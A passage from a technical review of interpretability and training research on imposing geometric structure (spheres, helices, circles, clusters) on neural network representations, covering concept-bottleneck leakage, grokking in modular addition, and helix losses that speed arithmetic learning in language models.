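The entrant then froze both networks and ran four tests on held-out texts. The ablation test set the code to zero. The replacement test replaced the code with points sampled from the two shells, as before. The swap test exchanged the codes of a country text and another text. The path test moved the code in small steps from the inner radius to the outer one.

| Test | Sphere | Helix |
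|---|---|---|
| Ablation: remaining AUC for country | 0.532 | 0.565 |
| Replacement: change in the country score | 3.50 | 2.69 |
| Replacement: change relative to the other labels | 73 times | 47 times |
| Swap: change in the country score | 4.44 | 7.19 |
| Swap: change relative to the other labels | 92 times | 128 times |
| Path: total fall in the country score | 3.50 | 5.17 |
| Path: steps in the expected direction | 100% | 100% |

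Some of these results are close to what the network was trained to produce. The replacement test measures almost exactly what causal pressure rewards, and its figures are the same ones that described the last stage of training. The comparison with the other labels is also less impressive than it looks, because training penalized changes in their scores. During the path test, the other 61 channels stay at their average, as they did in tail fitting, which trained the country score to follow the radius. These tests show that the effects of training carry over to texts the network had not seen, but they would be much stronger evidence if the network had formed the sphere without being trained to.

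The swap and the ablation are more informative. Causal pressure used sampled points, whereas a swap inserts a code that the network computed for a real text. After ablation, the network ranks texts little better than chance, so no copy elsewhere in the layer can replace the code by itself. Toy network C would have failed this test because it has two copies. However, the ablation sets the code to zero, which lies on neither shape, so it could have disturbed the later layers in other ways. Giving every text the same ordinary point on the shell would be a cleaner ablation.

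The results give the size of the shifts but not how often they flipped the answer. A shift of 4.44 flips a prediction only if the network was not too certain to begin with. The *BlueDot Technical AI Safety Puzzle submission* reports the share of flipped answers for its own imposed code. In that network, three other labels form an address that selects which of eight neurons, called lockers, stores the country label, and a paired locker stores the opposite value. Rewriting the selected pair flipped the answer in 94.5% of cases. Rewriting a randomly chosen wrong pair should have had no effect, but it flipped the answer in 28.7%. The network therefore uses the lockers, but its answer also depends on pairs the address did not select, which only the wrong-pair control shows.

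That entry also found non-linear copies of country, which a linear test would have missed. Early versions of the locker network kept these copies in the remaining neurons, and even after adversarial training a small neural network could recover country from those neurons with a score of 0.666. The sphere network's adversaries were linear, so its training did not directly penalize non-linear copies. Such copies may exist, though the ablation suggests that the later layers don't rely on them.

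The entrant reports no repeated training runs with different random seeds. The jump from 0.02 to more than 3 is too large for this to matter much, but smaller differences are harder to interpret. On the sphere, the adversary on the 61 channels lowered the score of a probe on those channels from 0.5758 to 0.5728, which could easily be chance, while the score of the linear probe on the whole layer rose to 0.6204. On the helix, the two scores fell by 0.04 and 0.07, respectively.

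### Does the sphere matter?

The label depends only on the radius, so a text's direction from the centre carries no information about country. The direction could still carry other information, as it does in BlueDot's own network, but the results suggest that it has no effect on the output.

A swap changes both the direction and the radius but moves the other seven scores by only about 0.05 on average, so direction has almost no effect on those labels. The country score fell by 3.50 along the single direction used in the path test, the same as the average over all directions in the replacement test. The later layers therefore seem to respond to the radius about equally in every direction. A more direct check would be to move the code around the sphere at a fixed radius and measure any change in the eight scores.

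The network uses the fact that one shell encloses the other. To recognize a country text in any direction, the last two layers need a boundary that surrounds the centre. They would not need one if a plane separated the classes in the three channels. But the later layers need only the radius from the sphere, so two concentric circles would work in the same way with one channel fewer.

On the helix, position along the coil seems to matter, though not in a useful way. At the one position tested, the path changed the country score by 5.17, almost twice the average change from sampled points. Swaps between real texts had an even larger effect. One explanation is that the real codes have gathered on part of the coil, as the low coverage suggests, and that the later layers have learned to use this part better than the rest. Sampled points would then have a smaller average effect because they cover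 the whole coil, including stretches where few texts lie.

We learn little about intermediate values from the smooth path, because a text either mentions a country or doesn't, and the losses push every text towards one of two radii. The score changes smoothly between those radii because tail fitting trained it to follow a smooth formula. The evidence supports the first of the three strengths of use, with the radius as a two-valued label.

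A different target could make the other coordinates useful. *Solving the BlueDot Puzzle* mentions an entry by Girish Gupta that places country texts on a globe by their real latitude and longitude. With that layout, swapping the code for France with the code for Japan could have a predictable effect if the network had a task that depended on location, but none of the puzzle's eight yes/no labels does.

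### The same problem in concept bottlenecks

Researchers found a very similar problem earlier in concept bottleneck models. These models first predict concepts that people understand, such as whether a bird has black wings, and then predict the species from those concepts. A user should be able to improve the answer by correcting a wrong concept, but this works only if the model bases its answer on what the concepts mean. Other information often leaks through or around them.

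In *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models*, Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues (2021) trained a network on handwritten digits to output the probability that a digit is a 4 and the probability that it is a 5, using data that contained neither. Both concepts were always false, so a second network that used them to tell odd digits from even ones should have been right half the time, but it was right 69% of the time. The probability of being a 4 depends on how far an image lies from the boundary for 4s, so a 7 and a 0 get slightly different values, and the second network had learned to use these differences.

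In the sphere network, the label bypassed the intended channel, whereas here extra information passed through it. Mahinpei and colleagues found that adding free channels for whatever the concepts leave out does not reliably prevent this. In a task with three independent concepts, they labelled two and left one free channel for the third. The free channel did not consistently learn the third concept, and it sometimes contained information about the other two.

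Leakage is easy to overlook because it doesn't directly make a model perform worse, as *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?* (2025) points out. The most obvious fix is to round each concept to yes or no before the next step, which *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes as an improvised information bottleneck. Rounding limits the information each concept can carry, but Mahinpei and colleagues found that even a modest number of meaningless yes/no concepts can reveal a lot about simple images.

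Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues for keeping some leakage and training the model to respond to its concepts anyway. Real lists of concepts are rarely complete, so a model that sees nothing else will be inaccurate. The proposal is an extra loss,

intervention loss = prediction loss after setting every concept to its true value.

This is very close to causal pressure, and the experiments isolate its effect. One model for recognizing birds had 22 concept channels and 500 free ones. Without the extra loss, correcting its concepts barely helped. With a strong extra loss, corrections improved its answers even though the free channels were still there. Before any correction, that model was 73.3% accurate, compared with 47.6% for a model restricted to the concepts. Causal pressure alone could therefore plausibly have made the sphere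 network use its code, even with the copies in place.

Espinosa Zarlenga also trained a network with the intervention loss but without any loss that trained its channels to represent concepts. The channels chosen for the interventions still came to predict their concepts, with a mean AUC of about 0.81. Training a network to use a channel can therefore create part of the representation, whereas the class-wise losses on the sphere created a representation that the classifier didn't use.

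The idea of training on interventions goes back at least to *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021). Its method, interchange intervention training, uses the same kind of swap as distributed alignment search, but it trains the network itself, rather than just a rotation, to give the outputs that the researcher's algorithm predicts. This would have been a natural alternative for the sphere because it works with codes from real texts instead of sampled points, but the swap test would then not have been independent of the training.

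Losses of this kind train a model's response only to the edits they include. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models*, show that a model trained on fully corrected concepts can still get worse when a user corrects only some of them. For example, suppose a model answers yes when two concepts are both present or both absent. If both are present but the model predicts that both are absent, its answer is still right. Correcting one concept makes the answer wrong, and correcting the other makes it right again. Verghese and colleagues reduced this harm with another loss, which penalizes any step in a series of corrections that makes the prediction worse. For the sphere, causal pressure covered only points near the two shells, so the path between them had to be tested separately, and one path per shape is a small sample.

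The sphere experiment also lacks a control that concept researchers use. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) retrains each model with the concept labels shuffled among the images, while the images keep their correct classes. A model that depends on the meaning of its concepts should then do no better than chance. One model passed, but another leaked strongly because its last step predicted the class from small differences in the concept values. The equivalent for the sphere would be retraining the network with texts assigned at random to the inner and outer shells, while keeping the true country labels for the predictions. If the network still recognized countries in new texts, it would have to be using the other 61 channels or some property of the code other than the intended radius.

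## Modular addition: imposing the right structure and the wrong one

Two July 2026 papers by Howe include the kind of shuffled control that the sphere experiment lacked. They study small transformers trained only on modular addition, rather than language models. An extra loss groups the training examples by the right answer, by a related but wrong quantity, or at random. Random grouping prevented the networks from learning to add. Grouping by the wrong quantity barely interfered, because computing that quantity requires the same components as computing the right answer.

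### Delayed generalization

In modular addition, a network receives two numbers from 0 to p − 1 and must output the remainder when their sum is divided by p. With p = 97, the answer to 60 + 50 is 13. The network trains on some of the possible pairs, often 30%, and researchers test it on the rest.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo p = 113. It soon answered every training pair correctly but still failed on the others. Its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training data). Researchers call this delayed generalization "grokking".

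The finished network had placed the numbers on several circles. On the circle with frequency k, the number n sits at kn/p of a full turn. The network's score for each candidate answer c is roughly a weighted sum of

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

over the circles it uses. Take p = 97 and k = 1. The angles of 60 and 50 are 222.68° and 185.57°, which add up to 408.25°. Subtracting a full turn leaves 48.25°, the angle of 13. However, 14 is less than four degrees further on and scores almost as high. On a circle with k = 22, neighbouring numbers are 82° apart, so the two circles together separate 13 from 14 easily:

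| Candidate | k = 1 | k = 22 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 14 | 1.00 | 0.15 | 1.14 |
| 17 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 1.80 |
| 88 | 0.15 | 1.00 | 1.14 |

The closest competing answers, such as 17, still score 1.80, and more circles would widen the gap. Nanda and colleagues' network uses five circles. When they removed the five corresponding frequencies, the network did no better than guessing, while removing all the others slightly improved its performance. Its embeddings also contained a sixth circle that later parts of the network hardly used.

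They then tracked these frequencies through training. The network first memorized the training pairs. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, the circle computation gradually formed, but accuracy on unseen pairs stayed low. That accuracy jumped only when weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, had begun to remove the memorized answers.

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes networks that average the two points on a circle instead of adding their angles. The midpoint between 60 and 50 lies at 204.12°, half of 408.25°, so doubling its angle gives the same answer as adding the angles. But the midpoint's distance from the centre depends on the difference between the two numbers. It is 0.95 for 60 and 50, and only 0.02 for 60 and 12, which lie almost opposite each other. For such pairs the network has to rely on its other circles. One of these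 networks also had three circles clearly visible in its embeddings that gave only 16.7% accuracy by themselves, compared with 99.7% for its three main circles.

Zhong and colleagues thought that networks with ordinary attention add angles and those without it average points. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (*On the geometry and topology of representations*, 2025) re-examined the published networks and found the same disc of midpoints in both kinds. They argue that pure angle addition doesn't occur in practice. So although the cosine formula describes the scores well, the network may not compute them by turning a point around a circle.

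### A loss that groups examples

Howe (2026), in *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay*, trained one-layer transformers on modular addition with p = 97 and added a contrastive loss, weighted by λ, to the prediction loss.

For each training example i, a linear map turns the 128 numbers of the final activation into 64, rescaled to a vector zᵢ of length 1. The contrastive loss for example i is the average, over all other members q of its group, of

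−log [ exp(zᵢ · z_q / 0.1) / Σ exp(zᵢ · zₐ / 0.1) ],

where the sum runs over all examples a other than i. Suppose that i has one partner and there is one outsider. If all three vectors are identical, the loss is 0.69. If the outsider's vector is perpendicular to the other two, it is nearly 0. The loss therefore pulls the members of a group together and pushes everything else away.

Howe compared three groupings:

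| Grouping | Members share | In the same group as (60, 50) |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | (a + b) mod 97 | (10, 3) |
| Difference | (a − b) mod 97 | (13, 3) |
| Random | Nothing | Arbitrary pairs |

The loss was otherwise the same, including its strengths, and the groups were about the same size. The sum grouping gives the network no new information, since it uses the same answers as the prediction loss.

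Howe imposes a set of clusters with these losses, none of which specifies a circle. The loss determines which examples belong together but not the order of the groups, because swapping the positions of two equally large groups leaves it unchanged. Any circles therefore have to come from the network itself.

### Success rates and delays

Howe counted a run as successful if it reached 95% accuracy on unseen pairs within 50,000 epochs.

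| Extra loss | Successful runs | Median epochs needed | Fastest run |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 of 10 | 19,950 | 5,500 |
| Sum, λ = 0.1 | 8 of 10 | 28,725 | 5,100 |
| Sum, λ = 0.3 | 6 of 10 | 33,325 | 2,850 |
| Sum, λ = 1 | 8 of 10 | 24,400 | 2,000 |
| Difference, all strengths | 14 of 15 | 25,200 | 12,950 |
| Random, all strengths | 0 of 20 | over 50,000 | – |

Grouping by the sum succeeded in 22 of 30 runs and the random grouping in 0 of 20. That gap is far too large to be chance, so the content of the grouping matters. But plain training, which imposes no grouping, succeeded every time. The right grouping therefore did not make success more likely, and the contrast mostly shows that a random grouping does harm.

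Each random seed fixes the starting weights, so Howe could compare runs that began identically. At λ = 1, six of the ten runs with the sum grouping generalized sooner than the matching runs without it, up to 2.75 times as fast, while two failed to generalize in the time allowed. The difference grouping typically slowed training by about a quarter.

Howe attributes the failures to the contrastive loss raising the weight norm, the overall size of the network's weights, from about 50 to between 105 and 150. Larger weights are known to delay grokking. To check whether the weight norm could also explain the successes, Howe repeated 15 of the runs without the contrastive loss but forced the weights to have the same norm at every step, and none generalized. So the sum grouping must have helped in some other way, enough to overcome the effect of the larger weights in most runs.

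### Why the wrong grouping still allows generalization

The sum and the difference are built from the same parts. For a circle with frequency k, let w = 2πk/p:

cos w(a + b) = cos wa cos wb − sin wa sin wb

cos w(a − b) = cos wa cos wb + sin wa sin wb.

The sum and the difference both require the two numbers to be on the same circle and use the same products, differing only in a sign. Training a network to represent the difference can therefore lead it to form circles that it can also use for the sum.

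The imposed clusters can't supply the answer, though, because the difference alone gives no information about the sum. The difference loss also pushes apart all the examples that have the same answer. This happens because 97 is odd, so the sum and the difference together determine both numbers, and two different examples with the same sum never have the same difference. The 14 successful networks must have computed the sum alongside the clusters, or in spite of them. For this task, a network evidently needs the components of the imposed structure but not their exact arrangement.

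Other work supports the idea of shared ingredients. *Two Speeds of Learning* (2026) froze networks trained on addition and fitted a linear probe for the difference, which worked better on networks that had grokked than on those that had not. But two tasks can share ingredients without sharing the whole circuit. In *Grokking Can Be Steered*, Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues (2026) retrained addition networks on subtraction. Networks with many nearly unused neurons adapted about twice as fast as those that used all their neurons, largely by using the spare ones.

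Howe predicted that a grouping built from different features would fail, and tested this in a second paper, *What Makes a Representational Prior Work?* (Howe, 2026). The new grouping puts two examples together if their first numbers are in the same band of ten and their second numbers are too, so (60, 50) joins (67, 52). The groups are about as large as before, and a network can learn the rule, but only 1 of 15 runs generalized. Howe concludes that, to work, a grouping must be expressible in the periodic features that the finished network uses.

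The bands may have failed simply because the band loss pulls numbers such as 60 and 67 together, whereas the sum and the difference both depend on the exact numbers. In that case, the network needed precision rather than a particular kind of feature. A band is partly compatible with periodic features, because its ten numbers form an arc on the circle with k = 1. Grouping examples by their product would help to separate these explanations, because the product also depends on the exact numbers (except when one of them is 0) but calls for circles with the numbers in a different order.

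A personal project page, *Grokking and the Fourier Manifold*, gives some evidence that the kind of feature matters. Its loss specifies the shape by pulling the number embeddings towards a few Fourier frequencies, and therefore towards circles. With p = 59, the network generalized after 1,416 epochs instead of about 55,000. It did not generalize with a loss that allowed the same number of directions but didn't require them to be periodic. These results come from single runs.

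### Weaker and shorter interventions

Howe's second paper also tested how little of the sum grouping is enough. One variant pairs each example only with its mirror image, such as (60, 50) with (50, 60). This doesn't require knowing the answers, only that order doesn't matter in addition. Only 31% of training examples have their mirror image in the training set. Other variants apply the sum grouping for a limited time or hold the weight norm at 45. The speed-ups below compare each run with plain training from the same seed.

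| Variant | Successful runs | Median speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Sum, throughout training | 8 of 10 | 1.25 times |
| Sum, epochs 0–2,000 only | 10 of 10 | 2.7 times |
| Sum, epochs 2,000–4,000 only | 10 of 10 | 2.1 times |
| Sum, epochs 2,000–10,000 only | 10 of 10 | 1.9 times |
| Sum, weight norm held at 45 | 10 of 10 | 8.6 times |
| Mirror images | 15 of 15 | 2.7 times |
| Mirror images, weight norm held at 45 | 5 of 5 | 17 times |

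The grouping helped most when Howe applied it for only the first 2,000 epochs, or 4% of the training budget. Removing it early also limits weight growth, which probably explains why applying it briefly works better than applying it for longer. Unlike the comparison with the random grouping, these results show a benefit over plain training.

The mirror images may help by acting as extra training data, which has little to do with circles. If a network treats (a, b) and (b, a) alike, training on 30% of the pairs effectively covers about 51% of them, and Nanda and colleagues found that the delay disappears when there is enough training data. Yildirim (2026), in *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking*, removed the delay by forcing attention to weight all tokens equally, which also makes it harder for the network to treat the two orders differently. Howe's explanation, which could also be true,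 is that mirror images have the same sum and so provide a small sample of the right grouping.

In the second paper, Howe corrects the large speed-ups found at a norm of 45. Plain training with the norm held near 45 is just as fast as training with the sum grouping. The grouping helps when the norm is too high. For every 10 units the norm rose above its best value, plain training became at least 31 times slower, while training with the sum grouping became only 1.22 times slower. The exact figures are uncertain because each setting had only three seeds, but the difference is very large. The grouping is therefore useful when nobody knows the best norm in advance.

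### Controlling geometry without choosing a shape

*How to Tame Grokking* (Kazanskii, 2026) guides training by adding a loss on the geometry of the activations, without specifying which examples belong together. The loss is the activations' total variance outside their d main directions, so it pushes them into fewer dimensions. On addition modulo 97, it cut the time to generalization from 362,100 steps to 6,900 in a multilayer perceptron, and from 66,400 to 33,000 in a transformer. Values of d from 16 to 64 all worked well, while values of 8 or less made learning slower and less reliable.

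Since such different targets worked, the benefit can't depend on matching one particular shape. Kazanskii hypothesizes that the loss penalizes memorized solutions more heavily because they spread over many directions. Timing also had a different effect than it did for Howe. The loss worked best when it began after 2,000 to 4,000 steps, and starting earlier slowed training. Perhaps a network needs to train freely for a while before it can manage with fewer dimensions, whereas a useful grouping can guide it from the beginning.

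Yildirim imposed a simpler constraint by rescaling every activation in the residual stream to length 1, which places it on a sphere. Together with a similar constraint on the output weights, this removed the delay for addition and multiplication. The same constraints failed completely on the task of combining rearrangements of five objects, where the order of the two inputs matters.

Hampton, Khan and Khan (2026), in *Dissecting Geometric Constraints in Grokking*, tested the components of this method separately in 960 runs. With weight decay, networks on the sphere generalized 8 to 37 times as fast as comparable networks off it. With neither weight decay nor normalized output weights, no network on the sphere generalized. Some networks off the sphere did, so the sphere was neither sufficient nor necessary for generalization. Rescaling the activations also changes the size of the output scores,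 so the speed-up may not come from the geometry. In another comparison, networks with the full method generalized quickly although their embeddings spread over about 80 dimensions, compared with 23 for ordinary networks. Fast generalization evidently doesn't require compact embeddings. This doesn't contradict Kazanskii's earlier result, which was measured on hidden activations.

### Whether the finished network reads the clusters

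Howe changed only the grouping and kept the form and strength of the loss fixed, which is a sound basis for claiming that the imposed structure changes how, and whether, a network learns. This doesn't show that the finished network uses the clusters to compute its answer. The contrastive loss acts on a 64-dimensional projection of a 128-dimensional activation, so the network could compute the answer from other directions. When the loss is applied only early in training, the clusters may not even survive, since nothing in the remaining 96% of the training budget rewards them directly.

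Howe's evidence about the networks' internals comes from measuring them, not editing them. In all 95 runs of the first paper, signs of circles or of clusters by sum appeared before a network generalized, and no network developed strong circles in its embeddings without generalizing. But a later paper, *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026), reports grokking runs that had formed complete structure by its measures but never generalized. Some of these runs showed stronger signs of progress than successful runs did just before generalizing.

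The difference grouping would allow a particularly clean test: find the directions that separate the difference clusters in a trained network, then swap that part of the activation between two examples. If the network doesn't use the clusters, the answer should stay the same. In a network trained with the sum grouping, the equivalent swap should change the answer to the other example's sum if the network uses the clusters. Howe reports neither test.

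*Grokking and the Fourier Manifold* describes networks that were given the right circles for two operations but did not learn to choose between them reliably. The networks had to add or multiply depending on a symbol in the input, and an extra loss pulled their embeddings towards the circles for both operations. About 77% of the embeddings' variation ended up in the intended frequencies, but a one-layer network answered only 26% of additions and 16% of multiplications correctly. Adding a second layer raised this to 35% and 32%.

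## A helix imposed on numbers while language models learn to add

Howe's networks learned only modular addition. Hong and colleagues tried a related method on language models that were learning ordinary addition alongside English text. They added a loss that pulls the representations of numbers towards a helix, and small models then learned to add several times faster. The benefit depended on the shape, the timing of the loss and the tokens it was applied to. Splitting numbers into digits, without any geometric loss, sped up learning by about as much.

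### Measuring the match with CKA

The loss needs a measure of how well the activations match the helix. Hong and colleagues use linear centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues introduced in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) to compare different networks. For each of the two arrangements, it measures every item's position from the average position and takes the dot product of every pair. Items on the same side of the centre get a positive number, and items on opposite sides get a negative one. CKA then compares the two resulting tables:

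CKA = Σ KᵢⱼTᵢⱼ / √(Σ Kᵢⱼ² × Σ Tᵢⱼ²),

where K is the table for the activations, T is the table for the target, and the sums run over all entries. The loss is 1 − CKA, averaged over the chosen layers.

Suppose the target places the numbers 0 to 3 at quarter turns around a circle of radius 1. Its table has a 1 for each number with itself, −1 for the opposite pairs 0–2 and 1–3, and 0 for neighbours. If the activations have the same four points but with 1 and 2 swapped, the opposite pairs are 0–1 and 2–3. The only nonzero entries the two tables share are the four 1s on the diagonal. The squares in each table add up to 8, so CKA is 4/8 = 0.5.

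| Arrangement of 0, 1, 2, 3 | Positions | CKA with the target |
|---|---|---|
| The target | (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0), (0, −1) | 1 |
| Turned, doubled in size and shifted | (5, 7), (3, 5), (5, 3), (7, 5) | 1 |
| Stretched in one direction | (3, 0), (0, 1), (−3, 0), (0, −1) | 0.78 |
| Evenly spaced on a line | −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5 | 0.57 |
| 1 and 2 exchanged | (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1), (0, −1) | 0.50 |

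CKA ignores shifts, rotations and overall size, but not stretching, which matters when there are more dimensions than items. Hong and colleagues first tried a loss that allowed any linear map from the activations to the helix. As with the probes for the seven weekdays, such a map can fit any target, even a shuffled one. That loss therefore hardly constrained the shape, and all targets had about the same effect.

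The table also shows that a CKA of 0.5 is not impressive, because in one pair of pretrained models the numbers' CKA with the helix was 0.62 even without the loss, and 0.94 with it.

A network can score close to 1 and still hold other information. If the network in the example also kept a faint one-hot copy of each number, with 0.3 in the active slot, CKA would still be 0.9995. In *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024) adjusted random data until it closely matched recordings from monkeys' brains. CKA could come close to 1 while the data still lacked information about the monkeys' task, because CKA gives little weight to directions with little variance. Hong and colleagues scale all coordinates of the helix to the same variance so that the loss doesn't underweight the fast circles, but it can still miss a faint second copy.

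The main control is a shuffled target, which uses the same points as the helix but assigns them to the wrong numbers by a fixed permutation, so 37 might be pulled towards the point for 82. The loss is as strong, and the shape as complex, as with the helix.

### Pretraining from scratch

Hong and colleagues trained models on educational web text. In the main setting, each sequence of 512 tokens ended with one addition problem using numbers up to 999, and these problems made up about 2% of the tokens. The helix had an extra circle with period 1,000 to cover this range. They applied the loss to the numbers being added, in layers 2 and 4, from 5% to 40% of the way through training.

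They report accuracy on unseen problems, averaged over all of training, so the score reflects how quickly a model learns as well as its final ability. A model that jumps from 0% to 100% halfway through training scores 50%, and one that does so after a tenth of training scores 90%.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Share of arithmetic | Without the helix | With the helix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 53 million | 300 million | 2% | 18.4% | 69.9% |
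| 190 million | 300 million | 2% | 29.1% | 78.5% |
| 505 million | 300 million | 2% | 24.4% | 77.4% |
| 53 million | 1.2 billion | 2% | 68.7% | 85.1% |
| 53 million | 300 million | 7% | 66.1% | 88.9% |
| 1.07 billion | 300 million | 7% | 53.3% | 89.4% |
| 1.07 billion | 703 million | 7% | 79.3% | 92.3% |

Each row averages eight pairs of runs, and the run with the helix did better in every pair. Each kind of model used its own best learning rate, which makes the comparison fairer. At a single shared rate, the smallest model would have appeared to gain 62 points in the main setting instead of about 51.

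In models trained on 300 million tokens of text with 7% arithmetic, the helix improved results by 23 to 36 points at all nine sizes, from 53 million to 1.07 billion parameters. The gain tended to be larger in larger models because the plain models did worse as they grew on a fixed amount of text, while the models with the helix stayed at 89–90%. When larger models also got proportionally more text, the gain no longer rose consistently with size. Training length seems to matter more than model size. At 190 million parameters, the gain was 33 points after 36 million tokens, 64 points after 84 million and 24 points after 300 million.

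Hong and colleagues tested the shuffled helix only at 53 million parameters. It lowered accuracy by 1.8 points with 2% arithmetic and by 23.6 points with 7%. The first drop was probably small because the plain model, at the same learning rate, scored only 9.4%. These results show that the benefit requires the right number at each point. But a wrong arrangement may itself do harm, so the control can't show how much a loss that imposes no particular arrangement would help. The comparison with plain training is therefore the better estimate of the benefit.

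### Fine-tuning an early checkpoint

OLMo-2 is a family of open language models whose developers released snapshots from throughout pretraining. Hong and colleagues took a snapshot of the 7-billion-parameter model after 9 billion tokens, when it could not yet add reliably, and fine-tuned it on 7,000 of the 8,100 possible sums of two two-digit numbers.

With the helix, the model answered 50% of unseen sums correctly after 900 steps, compared with 4,150 steps without it. The model with the helix passed 90% after 1,400 steps and ended at 99.9% after ten passes through the data, compared with 61.9% for the plain model. In longer runs, the plain model took about five times as long as the model with the helix to reach 90%, and it ended at about 95%. With the shuffled helix, the model didn't reach 50% within ten passes. When training started from a later checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, the plain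 model still took almost three times as long as the model with the helix to reach 90%, but it nearly caught up within ten passes.

Hong and colleagues tested whether the model had learned about addition in general or had received information about particular answers through the loss. They left 15 numbers out of the sums used for fine-tuning at the 42-billion-token checkpoint. On problems with those numbers, the helix raised accuracy from 16.2% to 29.3%. When they also left the 15 numbers out of the geometric loss, accuracy still rose to 24.6%. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on the loss placing those numbers directly.

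In a harder experiment, the helix helped mainly with large sums. The 9-billion-token checkpoint learned from 7,000 sums of numbers up to 999, less than 1% of the possible pairs. Without the helix, it memorized them and got 0.8% of new sums right. With the helix, it got 51.0% right when the total was 1,000 or more, but only 6.3% when the total was smaller.

The difference comes from how the tokenizer splits numbers. An answer such as 1,255 becomes "125" and "5", so the units digit has its own token. Hong and colleagues found that the model had learned a general rule for the units digit, but predicted the higher digits about as accurately as if it had copied them from the most similar sum in the training set. An answer below 1,000 is a single token, and copying it from a similar sum rarely gives the exact answer. At the 42-billion-token checkpoint, the model with the helix got 28.6% of these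 smaller sums right, which copying can't explain.

### Which shapes help

To learn which properties of the helix matter, Hong and colleagues replaced it with other targets while fine-tuning OLMo-2 on 1,500 two-digit sums. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with fine-tuning without a geometric loss. The column headings give the model's size and number of pretraining tokens.

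| Target | 1B model, 42B tokens | 7B model, 42B tokens | 7B model, 84B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helix | +29.5 | +10.8 | +9.9 |
| One slot for each tens digit and each units digit | +10.0 | +3.6 | +2.8 |
| Separable remainders and tens digits, no set shape | +7.3 | +4.1 | +4.2 |
| Only the period-100 circle and the size | −1.5 | −3.5 | −3.7 |
| Periodic peaks without separable remainders | −2.4 | −5.4 | −7.7 |

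Fu and colleagues had shown by measurement that a probe can't always read a number's last digit from a strong periodic pattern. In the last row, Hong and colleagues tested this by intervention. They kept the pattern but added large fixed noise to the coordinates with periods 2, 5 and 10, so that numbers with the same remainder no longer lay together. This target did harm, but it doesn't isolate separability perfectly because it also pulls every number towards a partly random position. In another experiment, ordinary noise on the helix steadily reduced the gain until it became a loss. The third row is therefore better evidence about separability, which by itself produced 25–42% of the helix's gain.

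The ideal helix was a better target than the geometry that the model eventually develops. The finished OLMo-2-7B's arrangement of numbers has a CKA of only about 0.76 with the helix. Pulling the 42-billion-token checkpoint towards this arrangement gave 17.6% accuracy, compared with 18.0% for plain fine-tuning and 28.3% for the ideal helix. In pretraining from scratch, however, the finished model's geometry produced 75–85% as much gain as the helix. Evidently, a model that already has a rough version of the helix needs a cleaner target, although a small model trained from scratch can benefit from an irregular one.

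### Multiplication and other concepts

Kreitner and colleagues' argument that circles suit addition but not multiplication applies here too. When Hong and colleagues fine-tuned one model on three operations at once, with one helix for all its numbers, the gains differed accordingly:

| Pretraining tokens | Addition | Subtraction | Multiplication |
|---|---|---|---|
| 42 billion | +13.0 | +18.9 | −11.8 |
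| 84 billion | +12.3 | +20.5 | −11.2 |
| 210 billion | −3.5 | −1.5 | −8.8 |

They conclude that the geometry must match the computation, but their multiplication results only partly support this. A target based on logarithms should suit multiplication, yet no target they tried, including this one, helped on problems in the training format. At the usual strength, all of them hurt performance. Weakening the loss enough removed the harm but produced no gain, so some of the damage comes from constraining the numbers at all. A few targets based on prime factors did help with multiplication problems in a new format, by up to 8.5 points.

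Applying the helix only to the second number in addition and subtraction problems avoided most of the conflict. Those two operations still improved, and multiplication fell by 1.0 to 1.5 points, compared with 3.0 to 9.2 points for a shared helix in the same experiment.

The clearest evidence that an imposed shape can fit well without improving accuracy comes from a test of 36 concepts. Hong and colleagues tried circles for cycles, lines for ordered sequences, spheres for places and trees for taxonomies. In all 216 runs, the loss moved the representations to a CKA of at least 0.91 with the target. But on tasks where the shape gives only the order of the items, such as finding the item three steps after another, accuracy improved reliably only for numbers and months. Eight other improvements were on tasks where the target already contains nearly all the answers, such as choosing which of two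 cities is closer to a third. Some models were already too good or too bad at a task for a benefit to show, so not all of the remaining cases are true failures.

The gain for months, 21.6 points at the 210-billion-token checkpoint, is interesting because Llama-3.1-8B doesn't do month arithmetic by rotating its circle of months. OLMo-2 may work differently, or it may use a tidier circle only to look up each month's number before adding, which would be consistent with Llama's mechanism.

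### When to apply the loss

In pretraining, the loss worked best when it began a little after the start of training. In runs with 7% arithmetic, where the loss acted on numbers in web text and stopped at 40% of training, the smallest model needed 86 million tokens to reach 90% accuracy if the loss began at 5% or 10% of training. It needed 112 million if the loss began at 20%, and 126 million if it began at the first step. Hong and colleagues suggest that the loss adds little before the model has formed any representation of numbers. Because the loss always stopped at the same point, starting it later also meant applying it for less time, which may partly explain why starting at 20% was worse than starting at 5% or 10%.

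The advantage of the window depends on the setting. When arithmetic was scarce and the loss acted on web text, the window beat a loss that started at the first step and stayed on by 18 points. When the loss acted directly on the numbers in the problems and arithmetic was more common, leaving it on throughout gave 88.6% and the window 88.9%. In that case the window mainly reduced the cost to language modelling. (When the team imposed six shapes together, leaving the losses on until the end gave the highest final accuracy.)

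Howe found that applying the loss in the earliest training window worked best for modular addition. Hong and colleagues found much the same when they imposed several circles on their own small modular-addition networks, although one run in five failed to generalize if the loss was on from the first step. Imposing a single circle helped only if it began after the network had memorized its training examples. The best time to start therefore depends on both the network and the target shape.

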